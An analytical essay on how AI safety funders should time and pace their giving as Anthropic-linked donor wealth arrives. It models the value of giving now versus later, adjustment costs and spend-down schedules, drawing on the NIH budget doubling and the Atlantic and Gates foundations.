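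People who work in philanthropy disagree about which rate is more likely. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", but he expects the risks and promise of AI to give these donors more urgency. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by a philanthropy adviser, compares the excitement with earlier enthusiasm for the Giving Pledge and donor-advised funds, and predicts a smaller change than many expect.

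### How much could reach AI safety

The Public Benefit Fund may give little to AI safety. Anthropic says most of its safety research will stay inside the company and that the fund will allow other kinds of giving, such as help for workers who lose out because of AI. The fund can't use its shares to pay for lobbying or political giving. Its first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers.

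Employees are a more likely source of AI safety funding than founders. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism. The founders have more varied interests, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that at least one will soon give to a savings programme for American children.

The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological threats, cyberattacks and young people as well as model safety. According to Manifund, it had not published a list of the grants by 1 November.

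The new money may also miss parts of the field. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, are unlikely to receive much from Anthropic's staff. For independent auditors, the money could create a conflict of interest. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but its employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do that work.

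The $219 billion in Anthropic pledges could bring AI safety roughly $0.3 billion to $8.8 billion a year in new money. The low estimate assumes that donors pay out 1.5% of the pledges a year and that 10% of this goes to AI safety. The high estimate assumes that they pay out 10% a year and that 40% of this goes to AI safety. (About half of Coefficient Giving's 2026 total is for AI safety.) The nine funders in the AI safety funder bulletin expect to spend $1.8 billion in 2026.

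### The argument for giving before the wave

In December 2025, almost a year before the IPO, Jeff Kaufman, who leads a project to detect new pandemics, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that donors who share the outlook of Anthropic's staff should give sooner. In his example, other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9%, but next year's by only 1%.

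We can turn this into a formula. Let S₀ be the field's total spending now and S₁ its total spending later, and suppose the value of the next dollar falls in proportion to total spending. This is the logarithmic case, where η is 1. A dollar given now is worth 1/S₀. If the donor invests the dollar and it grows R times, the later gift is worth R/S₁. Dividing the later value by the present one gives

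value of waiting = R × S₀ / S₁.

If invested money triples while the field's spending grows from $2 billion to $20 billion a year, giving later is worth 30% as much as giving now (3 × 2/20). The investment would have to grow tenfold to break even. With Cook's estimate of 0.7 for η in research, the budget ratio is raised to the power 0.7, and giving later is worth about 60% as much as giving now.

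Manifund's warning that other donors' AI fortunes will dilute later gifts amounts to a claim that S₁/S₀ will exceed R. If AI shares triple, a donor who held them while waiting can give three times as much, but so can Anthropic's founders.

The table applies the formula to the four combinations above, with existing funders spending $2 billion a year. The third column assumes the donor holds ordinary investments that return 7% a year for three years. The last column assumes the donor holds AI shares that triple in value, and that the pledges triple with them.

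| Yearly payout, and share to AI safety | New money for AI safety, at $73 a share | Value of waiting, ordinary investments | Value of waiting, AI shares triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, 10% | $0.3 billion | 105% | 201% |
| 1.5%, 40% | $1.3 billion | 74% | 101% |
| 10%, 10% | $2.2 billion | 58% | 70% |
| 10%, 40% | $8.8 billion | 23% | 21% |

Giving now is therefore better if the new donors give quickly, even if the donor's own shares rise a lot in value. If the new donors give as slowly as earlier wealthy donors did, dilution is little or no reason to hurry.

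The $20 billion example is above this range. To add $18 billion a year, the field would need about half of Ransohoff's $37 billion, or 8% of all the Anthropic pledges every year.

### If the money is late, small or goes elsewhere

Kaufman acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that the IPO could take years, or that employees might support causes he didn't. One commenter guessed a 50% chance that the company would never list its shares, and the prediction market Kaufman cited had a median listing date of June 2027. Anthropic listed seven months before that date, so the doubt about the IPO is resolved.

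There are other reasons to doubt that all the expected money will be donated. A commenter wrote that few people under 40 have given away millions after a sudden windfall, because many find reasons to keep money they had meant to donate. The share price has also swung widely. It fell from its opening price to $73 in eight days, which cut the value of the founders' pledge by about a third.

Charities learned the danger of counting on one fortune when FTX collapsed in 2022. But Kaufman told Transformer that creditors would have no claim on donations from honestly earned Anthropic shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. That protection would cover only money that donors have already given.

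Uncertainty about how much new money will arrive can reverse the formula's answer. Suppose the field is equally likely to grow to $20 billion or stay at $2 billion, and the donor's money triples either way. Waiting is worth 30% as much as giving now if the field grows and 300% as much if it doesn't. The average is 165%, so the donor should wait. Putting the average budget of $11 billion into the formula instead gives 55%, which favors giving now. Each dollar does so much more in a small field that even a moderate chance of the field staying small can outweigh the dilution.

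This result depends on the donor's money growing even if the pledges fail. If the donor holds AI shares, their value will probably rise and fall with the pledges. If the money triples when the pledges come through and halves when they don't, waiting is worth on average only 40% as much as giving now. A donor who wants to save in case the AI fortunes disappear should therefore hold something other than AI shares.

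A larger field may also have better uses for money, such as experienced organisations and new research methods. If the field later has m times as many opportunities of the same quality, waiting is worth m times as much. In the $20 billion example, waiting and giving now are worth the same when m is about 3.3.

Funding opportunities in AI safety do seem to grow. Berger reported that more capable AI systems had already made safety experiments easier by 2025. Other causes can already absorb far more money. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a collection of articles on global poverty, includes an argument that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively. Dilution is a greater concern in a field as small as AI safety.

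Another commenter on Kaufman's post argued that any advantage from giving early should be small, because the largest funders should already have moved money between years until a dollar did equal good in each. If these funders expect new donors with AI fortunes, they can spend more now and leave later years to those donors.

Coefficient Giving has since done some of this. By the formula, the growth in the nine funders' spending made a dollar given in 2025 worth 3.3 times as much as one given in 2026. Kaufman's advice therefore worked well for AI safety donors, but mostly because Coefficient Giving spent more. Anthropic's staff had little chance to sell shares before November, apart from a sale of up to $6 billion that began in February. The field's higher spending also reduces the advantage of giving early from now on.

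### Gifts that build organisations

Kaufman later explained that his argument was more about smooth growth than about the falling value of each extra dollar. A charity can probably use $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year better than $1.1 million and $10.1 million, because the extra $100,000 this year helps it prepare. He thought the best early gifts help organisations use later money well, and he regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began funding it.

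GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, is an example from another field. Recipients need phones, so the charity raised money this year for a supply chain that can deliver many more of them. Funding cash transfers instead would have helped some families immediately but left the charity no better able to handle a large gift in 2028.

A gift that fills a gap pays for work this year that would not otherwise happen, and its value doesn't depend on what other donors do later. But the value of a gift that builds an organisation depends on how much money arrives afterwards and how well donors would have used that money without the gift.

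Suppose $1 million now would let an organisation spend $40 million in 2029 that would otherwise go to projects half as good. The gain equals $20 million of 2029 spending. If the field has grown tenfold by then, each of those dollars does a tenth as much good as a dollar spent today, so the gift does as much good as $2 million spent now on filling gaps. If there is only a 50% chance that the $40 million arrives, the expected value falls to $1 million, and the gift is no better than filling a gap. It may be worse, because an organisation that hired for growth might have to lay people off.

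### Why small and large donors should differ

Under the formula, small donors can treat S₀ and S₁ as fixed and give everything in whichever year has the higher value, which matches Trammell's advice to them. A large donor changes these totals, since each extra dollar it gives now raises S₀ and makes the next dollar less valuable.

In the $20 billion example, a donor should give now until the field's present spending reaches a third of its later spending, because invested money triples. That takes about $4.7 billion on top of the existing $2 billion. A donor with less than $4.7 billion should give everything before the new money arrives. A donor with $10 billion should give about $7.3 billion now and keep $2.7 billion, which grows to $8 billion. In the milder case, where new money adds $2.2 billion a year and the donor holds ordinary investments, the $4.7 billion threshold falls to about $1.4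 billion.

These amounts assume that the field could spend several times its budget in one year without waste, which it almost certainly can't. Even so, nearly every AI safety donor is small by this threshold, except Good Ventures and the holders of the new AI fortunes.

Small donors also have an advantage in funding early projects, because large funders are short of staff to assess grants. A donor who already knows a promising team can support it without adding to the large funders' queue. The donor can also choose work that the wave of new money is likely to miss. The formula should use spending on the kind of work the donor supports. If Anthropic's staff will never fund campaigns to halt AI development, for example, the budget for those campaigns may barely grow. Dilution then gives a donor to such campaigns less reason to rush, though the gift will probably stay valuable for longer.

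A large funder must consider how others will respond, as in Trammell's model of patient and impatient funders. If it spends heavily now because it expects the AI donors to pay later, and they don't, its grantees will face a sudden drop in funding that nobody else can make up. If a small donor makes the same mistake, the field loses little. The AI donors might also take MacAskill's advice and give only 5% of their money before 2030. That would release about $11 billion from the Anthropic pledges for all causes over roughly three years. Most of the dilution would then come later, and existing funders would have to support the field for longer than they expected.

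## Is it better to raise spending in steps or steadily?

A funder whose forecast has changed can move its budget to the new level at once or spread the change over several years. Spreading it makes sense if the forecast is likely to move back or if sudden changes waste money.

### Forecasts move in both directions

In April 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures moved its median dates for advanced AI earlier. But one of the main medians on Metaculus, for "weakly general" AI (a less demanding standard than AGI), moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, to August 2028.

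If a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, a shift toward shorter timelines is no reason to expect another shift in the same direction. It therefore doesn't make sense for a funder to raise its budget further than the new forecast justifies, or to wait for the forecast to settle.

Suppose a forecaster gives short timelines a 40% chance. Over the next year, there is a one in three chance that strong evidence will raise this to 70%, and a two in three chance that its absence will lower it to 25%. The weighted average is 40%, the same as today. If it were 50%, the forecaster would already have reason to say 50%. A forecast can be more likely to move one way than the other, as this one is, but the less likely move must then be larger.

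This rule averages over all possible futures, including those in which AGI arrives within the year. But a funder only has to set next year's budget if AGI hasn't arrived, and a year without AGI makes the funder slightly less confident in short timelines. For the funder who gives even odds to a 20% and a 4% yearly chance of AGI, a year without it lowers the simple rule's spending rate from 6.7% to 6.3%. The funder can predict this drop and plan for it. The same effect probably explains part of the change on Metaculus. If the yearly chance of AGI stayed constant, each year without it would move the median date a year later.

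Uncertainty about the forecast slightly raises the expected spending rate. If the funder's credence in the short scenario is equally likely to rise from 50% to 70% or fall to 30%, its best rate will be 9.1% or 5.3%, which averages to 7.2%, half a percentage point above today's rate. This roughly offsets the decline in the best rate as time passes, so next year's expected target is about the same as this year's. Waiting for the forecast to settle therefore has no benefit by itself, and the case for changing spending gradually has to rest on the drawbacks of changing it quickly.

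### When larger changes cost disproportionately more

Economists call the cost of changing the level of spending an adjustment cost. For a funder, it includes rushed grants, poor hires and later layoffs. Models of business investment often assume that it rises with the square of the change, so doubling the change quadruples the cost.

The economists Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen argued in *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008) that costs rise steeply when a research budget grows fast, because people and equipment take time to become available. They added that studies find larger adjustment costs for research and development than for other kinds of investment.

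Suppose a funder's target rises from $100 million to $300 million a year. Each year below the target costs the square of the shortfall, and each change costs c times the square of the change. If c is 1, raising the budget by $100 million in one go does as much harm as falling $100 million short for a year. A funder that spreads a rise of G over n equal yearly steps pays a total of

G² × [(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n) + c/n].

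The first term in the brackets adds up the shortfalls in the years before the last step, and c/n is the cost of the changes. The table is in units of $100 million, so G is 2.

| c | One step | Two equal steps | Three equal steps | Best unequal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 5.2 |

Among plans with equal steps, one step is best if c is below 0.5, two if c is between 0.5 and 1.83, and three or more if c is above 1.83. These thresholds are the same for any G, so in this model a large rise doesn't need more steps than a small one.

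The last column shows that unequal steps are cheaper still. In the best plan, the funder can't gain by moving part of the rise from one year to another. If s_t is the shortfall in year t, this requires

(1 + 2c) × s_t = c × (s_(t−1) + s_(t+1)).

To satisfy this, the funder closes the same fraction of the remaining gap every year. The fraction is 83% if c is 0.25, 62% if c is 1, and 43% if c is 3. With c at 1, the budget goes from $100 million to $224 million, then $271 million, then $289 million. So when costs rise with the square of the change, gradual adjustment is always best, but the funder still makes most of the change in the first year unless those costs are very high.

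In this model, a nearer end date doesn't justify closing more of the gap in the first step. With c at 1, a funder with two years left should close 60% of the gap, and one with a year left should close 50%, because the higher budget has less time to make up for the cost of the change. Shorter timelines raise the target but hardly affect how quickly the funder should approach it.

### When every change costs the same

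Some of the work of raising a budget doesn't depend on the size of the increase. A new budget may need a board decision, a new strategy and new approval rules, whether it is 20% higher or three times as high. Coefficient Giving ran a project in spring 2026 to speed up its grantmaking, and the effort of redesigning its process probably depended little on how many grants would later go through it.

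With a fixed cost, two steps cost twice as much as one. The funder should use a threshold rule, which leaves the budget alone until it is far enough from the target and then moves it all the way. The best threshold depends on how much the target moves. If the target typically moves by σ a year in either direction, it takes b²/σ² years on average to drift a distance b from the budget. The cost of being off target over that time averages b⁴/(6σ²). If F is the cost of each change, the average yearly cost is

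Fσ²/b² + b²/6,

which is lowest when b = (6Fσ²)^(1/4).

For example, suppose changing the level of spending does as much harm as being $50 million off target for a year, and the target typically moves by $50 million a year. The funder should change spending when the gap between spending and the target reaches about $78 million, which happens every two and a half years on average. If the target moves twice as much each year, the threshold rises by only 41%.

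A funder with $10 billion who weighs average waits of 5 and 25 years can express this threshold as a change in forecast. If the funder's credence in the short scenario rises from 10% to 20%, the spending target rises by $41 million, which is too little to act on. If it rises from 70% to 80%, the target rises by $202 million, and the funder should act. Cook found that funders gain little by responding to small shifts in credence, and under the simple rule this is most true for funders who still think short timelines are unlikely.

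Factories often behave as if they face a fixed cost each time they change employment. *Labor Demand and the Structure of Adjustment Costs* (Hamermesh, 1988) found, using monthly data from individual plants, that employment stayed the same after small changes in demand and jumped straight to a new level after large ones. Employment across a whole economy seems to change smoothly only because plants make their jumps at different times.

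Later work reached similar conclusions. Hamermesh and Pfann (1996), in *Adjustment Costs in Factor Demand*, concluded from a growing number of such studies that the usual assumption of squared costs fits worse than the alternatives. Caballero, Engel and Haltiwanger report that threshold models also explain investment across US manufacturing much better than models with squared costs. But Cooper and Haltiwanger (2006), in *On the Nature of Capital Adjustment Costs*, fit plant data best with a model that combined fixed and squared costs.

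If charitable funders resemble factories in this respect, they should ignore small gaps between their actual and ideal spending, then close large ones in one or two big moves. But jumps in investment at individual factories average out across thousands of plants. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the AI safety money that the main funders expect to spend in 2026, so a jump in its spending makes the whole field's spending jump.

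### If the new forecast turns out to be wrong

Suppose there is a probability p that, after a year, the target goes back to $100 million. A funder that went straight to $300 million must then pay for a cut of $200 million, while a funder that took half the rise has to cut only $100 million. If c times the square of the change is also the cost of a cut, one step is better than two only when

c < 1/(2 + 4p).

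Without a chance of reversal, the limit is 0.5. With a 25% chance it falls to 0.33, and with a 50% chance to 0.25.

However, this calculation leaves out the chance that the target rises further. If a well-calibrated funder sets its target at $300 million and sees a 25% chance that it will return to $100 million, the target must average about $367 million in the other 75% of cases. A funder that made only half the increase would then have to raise its spending much further. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so the limit goes back to 0.5.

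So a chance of reversal is a reason to move slowly only in certain cases, such as when a funder suspects it has overreacted to recent news, or when its cuts do more damage than increases of the same size. In the first case, it should also lower its target. If a cut does three times as much damage as an equal increase, one step is better than two only if c is below 0.29, even after including the chance of a further rise. The best evidence on how cuts compare with increases comes from medical research in the US.

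### What happened when the US doubled its medical research budget

The US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and its budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. According to *The writing on the wall*, growth had averaged about 9% a year since 1970 and was close to 15% a year during this doubling. After allowing for the rising cost of research, Freeman and Van Reenen put the total increase from 1998 to 2003 at 66%.

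Congress and the Bush administration then almost froze the budget. By 2013 it was $29.3 billion, only $2.1 billion more than in 2003, and inflation had reduced its value by 21.7%, according to *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020*. If the two inflation adjustments are comparable, the agency's real budget in 2013 was about 30% above its 1998 level. Steady real growth of less than 2% a year would have reached the same level without a boom or a slump, though the agency would have spent less along the way.

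Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, say the doubling surprised the scientists it affected. They report that yearly awards rose by 47% between the late 1990s and 2003, but applications rose by 43%, so the success rate stayed at about 30%.

They also used surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003, covering 3,669 postdocs, who are researchers with doctorates in temporary posts. After the doubling, postdocs stayed in these posts longer. The number of publications and conference papers they produced did not change significantly, but international researchers with permanent US residence produced more of both. The study covers only one group of researchers over a few years, and the results of extra research may take longer to appear.

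Students responded to the boom as well. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that each additional NIH-funded student place brought in about one more new doctoral student the same year. A 1% rise in biomedical scientists' relative pay came with about 3.4% more enrolments. These students reacted to current conditions, but a biomedical doctorate usually takes more than five years, so many graduated just as funding stagnated. Since 2006, US programmes have generally produced more new doctorates than growth in related jobs could absorb.

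Freeman and Van Reenen explain the slump with a model economists use for factory building. A company that wants more capacity invests heavily until it has enough, then cuts investment sharply even if demand stays high. In research, new hires are the equivalent of new factories.

Suppose a field employs 1,000 researchers and 5% leave each year. If it grows by 15% a year for five years, it roughly doubles, and in the fifth year it hires about 350 people. When growth stops, it needs only about 100 new people a year, a 71% drop. If the field instead takes ten years to double, it hires about 230 people in the last year, and hiring then falls by 56%. Slower growth makes the drop smaller, but any field that has trained people for continued growth will have too many when growth ends.

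Unlike in this example, real NIH spending fell after the growth stopped. Between 2003 and 2006, the agency cut new awards by 20%, yet applications kept rising because scientists at risk of losing their funding applied more often. By 2007, winners had submitted about two proposals for each award. Freeman and Van Reenen suspected that this also made research more conservative, since applicants avoided big questions that reviewers might reject. The agency also cut the number of lead scientists in its own laboratories by 9%.

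These results suggest that a cut does more damage than an equal increase does good, at least when the cut comes soon after rapid growth. They are weaker evidence that a slower increase would have worked better, because there is no record of the same years under a gradual budget. Freeman and Van Reenen say only that the data are consistent with that view, and they accept that a sharp increase is sometimes preferable. *The writing on the wall* also describes institutions that had come to depend on expansion well before 2000, hiring more investigators, building more laboratories and tying more salaries to NIH grants. Decades of fairly steady growth had also encouraged this dependence.

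In *Doubling Down*, Sampat (2023) judges the effects of the doubling "mixed, at best". He blames the trouble partly on the later plateau and partly on yearly budgets, which created pressure to spend quickly during the boom. He favours gradual, lasting increases and experiments on how to choose grants.

A philanthropist with an endowment can avoid part of this problem. The NIH must spend its allocation each year and can't carry money over, according to Hur and colleagues. A private funder can commit money during a boom and keep enough invested to pay its grantees through a bad year. Freeman and Van Reenen proposed a similar reserve for universities, funded by a small extra payment in each grant, to support researchers when budgets stopped growing.

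AI safety funding is also growing much faster than medical research funding did. The NIH took five years to double its budget, while Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments doubled in 2025 and should almost triple in 2026. But AI safety organisations can recruit experienced engineers from companies, so they depend less on training that takes five years or more.

### How AI safety funders argue about speed

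The arguments for raising spending quickly are mostly about lost time that later funding can't make up for. A slow start delays hiring and planning, but a charity whose budget triples in January won't have three times as many good staff by December.

A funder can deal with both problems by raising its commitments in one step and its payments in several. Epoch AI is using a three-year grant to roughly triple its capacity. It can sign leases and make permanent offers immediately because it knows the money is coming. The funder avoids most of the disadvantages of a sudden change because the grantee can grow at its own pace.

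Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff time resembles an adjustment cost that rises steeply, because new grantmakers take time to hire and train, and existing ones can take on more work only by rushing. But part of the work depends on the number of grants rather than their size. A funder that doubles its spending by making larger grants to groups it already trusts needs few extra staff, so a sudden increase tends to favour organisations that are already large.

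A large, visible step may also persuade people to start new organisations. Coefficient Giving thinks that many people, especially staff at leading AI companies, could do more good by founding their own projects. Someone with a well-paid job is more likely to leave it if funders have clearly committed large sums than if funders might do so in three years. The NIH doubling supports part of this argument, because students responded immediately to the available money. But they ignored the chance that it would stop, and founders could make the same mistake. A funder that wants to attract founders should announce both how much money it has and how long it will last.

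The online post *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* goes much further, arguing that funders have been far too cautious in the past five years and should aim to spend $1–50 billion a year across the field within two to three years. Since ordinary grants can't grow that fast, it recommends paying for AI systems to do much of the research. This would remove most of the hiring problem if they can do the work well enough. The field's main funders already expect to spend $1.8 billion in 2026, which is within that range but near the bottom.

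Many people who remember 2022 worry that spending money quickly attracts the wrong applicants. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a post on an effective altruism forum, quotes a warning from April 2022, when the movement was newly rich: "There's easy money to be had. And the vultures are coming." The warning was about people who pretended to care about a cause to win grants, and online groups that shared tips for getting through selection. FTX collapsed seven months later, so nobody learned how the movement would have handled the problem.

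These reports are anecdotes, and some readers didn't find them convincing. One commenter thought that new donors would mostly choose charities themselves, as Moskovitz and Tallinn have, instead of giving money to a community. Another suggested funding only applicants who have already done something new on the problem.

How much opportunism a funder attracts probably depends more on its standards than on how fast it increases spending, but a funder under pressure to spend quickly has less time to check applicants. Coefficient Giving says it chooses having an effect over moving money when the two conflict, and that it expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. A funder that follows this rule will sometimes miss its spending target, but that is usually a smaller mistake than lowering its standards.

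Expected money can change behaviour before it arrives. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, written by an adviser to donors who support animal charities, describes what could happen if hundreds of organisations pitched to Anthropic staff individually. Each would need several fundraisers, and competition would tempt them to exaggerate. The adviser recommends that donors give through specialist funds, but acknowledges a conflict of interest because their employer recommends such funds.

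Some commenters replied that a few funds with similar views would take fewer risks and miss unusual projects. They pointed to the FTX Future Fund, which let many individuals make grants on its behalf. One defender of specialist funds, who had almost received such a grant, guessed that the scheme also wasted a lot of money. Both sides may be right, because a scheme that backs unusual projects will fund more failures as well as more successes.

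Sudden wealth can also discourage criticism of the donors. A commenter on the post about 2022 suggested that many organisations could limit the share of their budget that comes from people with large stakes in AI companies, and that groups working on especially sensitive AI questions should probably refuse major gifts from these people. They proposed longer grants for the most sensitive groups, with some protection against non-renewal. Longer grants would also protect grantees against the abrupt cuts that caused most of the damage after 2003.

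### Raising budgets before the new money arrives

Some grantmakers, including Coefficient Giving, are raising their budgets in 2026 partly to prepare for the AI fortunes. A field that has already grown can absorb a further increase more easily, because the later jump is smaller.

The model of squared costs shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a jump of size J will come next year with probability q. The funder can raise spending this year by a share x of the jump. If it does, it spends more than today's target for a year, and it has to cut back if the money never comes. Adding up these costs and choosing the x that makes the total smallest gives

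x = cq/(1 + 2c).

If the new money would add $2.2 billion a year to the field's budget and c is 1, the best early increase is about $730 million if the money is certain to come, $550 million if it has a 75% chance of coming, and $370 million if it has a 50% chance. If cuts cost three times as much as increases, the best early increase in the 50% case falls to $275 million.

It is therefore worth preparing for the wave even though it may not come, but at this value of c the early increase should cover at most a third of the jump. The formula counts all spending above today's target as a loss. If a dollar does more good early because the new money will reduce the value of later gifts, the best early increase is larger.

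### Which kinds of spending can rise at once

Grants within a single budget usually differ widely in how hard they are to scale up or down, so a funder doesn't need to change them all at the same speed. Grantees can buy more computing power with almost no extra hiring, and Coefficient Giving already encourages its strongest grantees to budget more for it and for higher salaries. Training people involves the longest delays and has the clearest record of harm when funding stops.

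| Use of money | What limits its growth | Better course after a large change of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for existing research groups | Little, if suppliers have capacity | One step |
| Growth of experienced organisations | Hiring and management | Commit in one step, pay over two to three years |
| New organisations | Founders and grantmakers' time | Announce the full amount now, release it as each group grows |
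| Training new researchers | Years of study, and jobs at the end | Steady increases that the funder can sustain |

Raising spending in one step suits a funder that supplies a small part of the field's money, because other funders can soften the effect if it later cuts back. It also suits a funder with enough capital to keep its commitments after a reversal. A funder that supplies half the field's money should be more careful with grants for permanent staff or training, even if its new forecast is right, because no other funder could replace those grants.

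If the forecast has moved only slightly, it is usually best to leave the budget alone. But the funder should add up small moves, so that five shifts of two percentage points in the same direction have the same effect on the budget as one shift of ten.

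## How can a funder write a spend-down schedule that survives a change of forecast?

A spend-down schedule sets out how much a fund plans to spend each year until it closes and who may change those amounts. The best records of such schedules come from foundations that chose a closing date for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Two foundations with closing dates

Chuck Feeney set up the Atlantic Philanthropies in 1982 and wanted to give his fortune away while he was alive. In 2002 the foundation, which then held $3–4 billion, decided to commit all its money by the end of 2016 and close by 2020. According to Atlantic's own account, *Operating for Limited Life* (Lurie 2020), the foundation planned to raise its budget over two or three years, spend about $400 million a year for ten years, and then wind down. A $3.5 billion fund that earns 7% and is spent evenly over 14 years would pay out nearly the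 same amount, $392 million a year.

Atlantic's grants exceeded the target in some years and fell when new chief executives changed priorities. After the 2008 financial crisis, grantees that had lost other funding asked Atlantic for more.

The Gates Foundation had planned to close within 20 years of Bill Gates's death, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. In May 2025 Gates brought the closing date forward to 31 December 2045 and said the foundation would spend more than $200 billion by then. That sum includes his future gifts as well as the endowment, according to Africa Solutions Media Hub's *Gates Foundation will double spending over next 20 years to accelerate progress* (2025).

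In January 2026 the Gates Foundation (2026) set its annual budget at $9 billion, after a four-year rise. It plans to hold that level for five years whatever the markets do and then increase it, according to *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (Beaty, 2026). Those five years will use $45 billion, so the foundation will have to average more than $10 billion a year over the following fifteen years to spend $200 billion in total.

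The foundation also capped its running costs at $1.25 billion a year, about 14% of its budget. Without the cap, it expected running costs to approach 18% of the budget by 2030. It will cut up to 500 of its 2,375 posts by 2030 and will adjust the target every year.

### Atlantic's last years

The Atlantic Philanthropies took ten years to plan its ending, and drew up a strategy for its final grants only in 2012, partly because it had changed leaders several times. It acknowledges that until about 2011 it operated much like a foundation with no end date. Its first lesson for other funders is to set goals long before the closing date and plan backward from them (The Atlantic Philanthropies, 2018).

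Because of the delay, Atlantic rushed some of its last grants. One project in California brought together several organisations to prepare school students for jobs in health care, though they had never worked with each other. Atlantic made the grants a few months before the staff member responsible left, and paid out most of the five-year budget within 18 months. The project ran into trouble immediately, and the few people still at Atlantic had to spend much of their time on it. Another rushed project, to finance clinics in poor areas, succeeded after Atlantic kept on the consultants who had helped design it and paid them to work with the grantee.

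Some grantees had come to depend on Atlantic, especially outside the United States, where few other foundations could replace it. "Growing a nonprofit organization is a lot easier than shrinking one," its chief operating officer told Lurie. Atlantic tried several remedies:

- It required grantees to raise matching funds for their final grants. Strong fundraisers managed this easily, but small groups often found one-off donors who didn't return.
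- It encouraged small Irish charities with similar aims to merge. Few went further than working together.
- It set up new organisations under its own former staff to continue some of the work, and two of them soon attracted other funders.

Atlantic managed its own staff better. It published a single formula for severance pay, and people who left up to three months before their planned date still received the full amount. Staff left in two rounds a year. Proscio reports in *Harvest Time for the Atlantic Philanthropies* that the staff fell from more than 120 to 56 by the end of 2014. But Atlantic cut its grants management team too quickly and had to hire again.

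Some of the work was still unfinished when the funding ended. The campaign against the US death penalty kept its other funders but faced an uncertain future, and Atlantic's project on dementia care in Ireland ran into changes in government policy. Atlantic commissioned both Proscio's reports and Lurie's, so an outside critic might judge it more harshly. Nobody can say how the same grantees would have fared if Atlantic had stayed open.

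### What changes when the end date is unknown

Atlantic's chief financial officer thought that managing its money was much like managing an ordinary foundation's until about five years before the end. After that, promises grew large compared with assets, and the fund could no longer absorb losses. An AI safety funder may already be in its last five years without knowing it. If it gives equal odds to two scenarios, one with an average wait of 5 years for AGI and one with 25, and assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival in each, the probability that AGI arrives within five years is about 40%.

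Unlike Atlantic, such a funder therefore can't tell grantees when the money will stop, give staff leaving dates, or move gradually into cash over its last two years. But it can copy Atlantic's accounting and severance terms. It can also write its plan for the final grants now and update it yearly, because it may not get five years' notice.

The lesson about dependent grantees still applies, but only if AGI doesn't arrive soon. In that case, the funder will lower its credence in short timelines and cut its budget, and some grantees will lose funding they depend on, as Atlantic's Irish charities did. If AGI does arrive soon, then under the simple rule grantees will have no further use for the money.

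### Which capital counts

In its last two years of grantmaking, Atlantic listed its assets and reduced the value of everything except cash by 5–25%, depending on how volatile each asset seemed. It then subtracted unpaid grants, grants in preparation, future running costs, and reserves for lawsuits and other surprises. It could promise whatever remained.

A spend-down schedule needs two figures, the whole fund and the part not yet promised to grantees, which can be much smaller. In 2012 Atlantic held $2.2 billion but had only $1.3 billion left to grant, according to ThinkAdvisor (2012). The funder should base its yearly spending target on the whole fund, because promised money is still invested, and count this year's instalments on old grants towards that target. The unpromised money limits how much the funder can still promise.

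AI funders may need larger reductions than Atlantic's. Suppose $4 billion of a $10 billion fund is in private shares of an AI company. Valuing those shares 25% lower brings the fund to $9 billion, so spending one-fifteenth of it means spending $600 million instead of $667 million. Anthropic's shares fell by more than 25% within days of listing, so that reduction may be too small.

AI shares may also rise when timelines shorten, which would increase the budget further. If credence in the short scenario goes from 50% to 70%, the target rises by 36%. If the $4 billion in shares also gains 50%, the total rise is 64%. A funder should therefore state in the schedule whether to value shares at current prices or at an average, such as the past year's.

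Atlantic also paid part of a grant with assets it couldn't easily sell. It still owed Cornell University $120 million of a $350 million grant, so it handed over private investments worth almost $160 million, and Cornell paid back the extra as the investments produced cash. A small research group with monthly salaries to pay usually can't manage such assets the way a large university can.

### Which timeline probabilities

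The schedule should name the forecast it uses, the definition of AGI behind it, and the date when the funder will check it. The Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI is about four years earlier than the one for AGI, so a funder that switches between the two definitions could move its target by several years without learning anything new.

The schedule should also specify whether the average wait for AGI in each scenario shrinks as time passes. If AGI has a constant yearly chance in each scenario, the average waits are still 5 and 25 years at the next review. If the scenarios refer to particular dates, the waits shrink to 4 and 24 years, then to 3 and 23. If a fund has $10 billion next year and a 70% credence in the short scenario, it would pay out $909 million with constant waits and $1 billion with shrinking ones.

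A funder might average the views of several forecasters it picks in advance. Otherwise it can choose whichever forecast supports the budget it already wanted.

### How often to revise

A yearly review fits the budget cycle, and the Gates Foundation also adjusts its staffing targets yearly. Atlantic reviewed its staffing every six months and concluded that it usually couldn't predict its needs more than two years ahead. An AI safety funder can't expect to do better, so any figures beyond the third year should be illustrative rather than commitments.

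A yearly review doesn't have to change the budget. If the funder follows a threshold rule, the schedule should state how large a gap will trigger a change.

### How much to promise for several years

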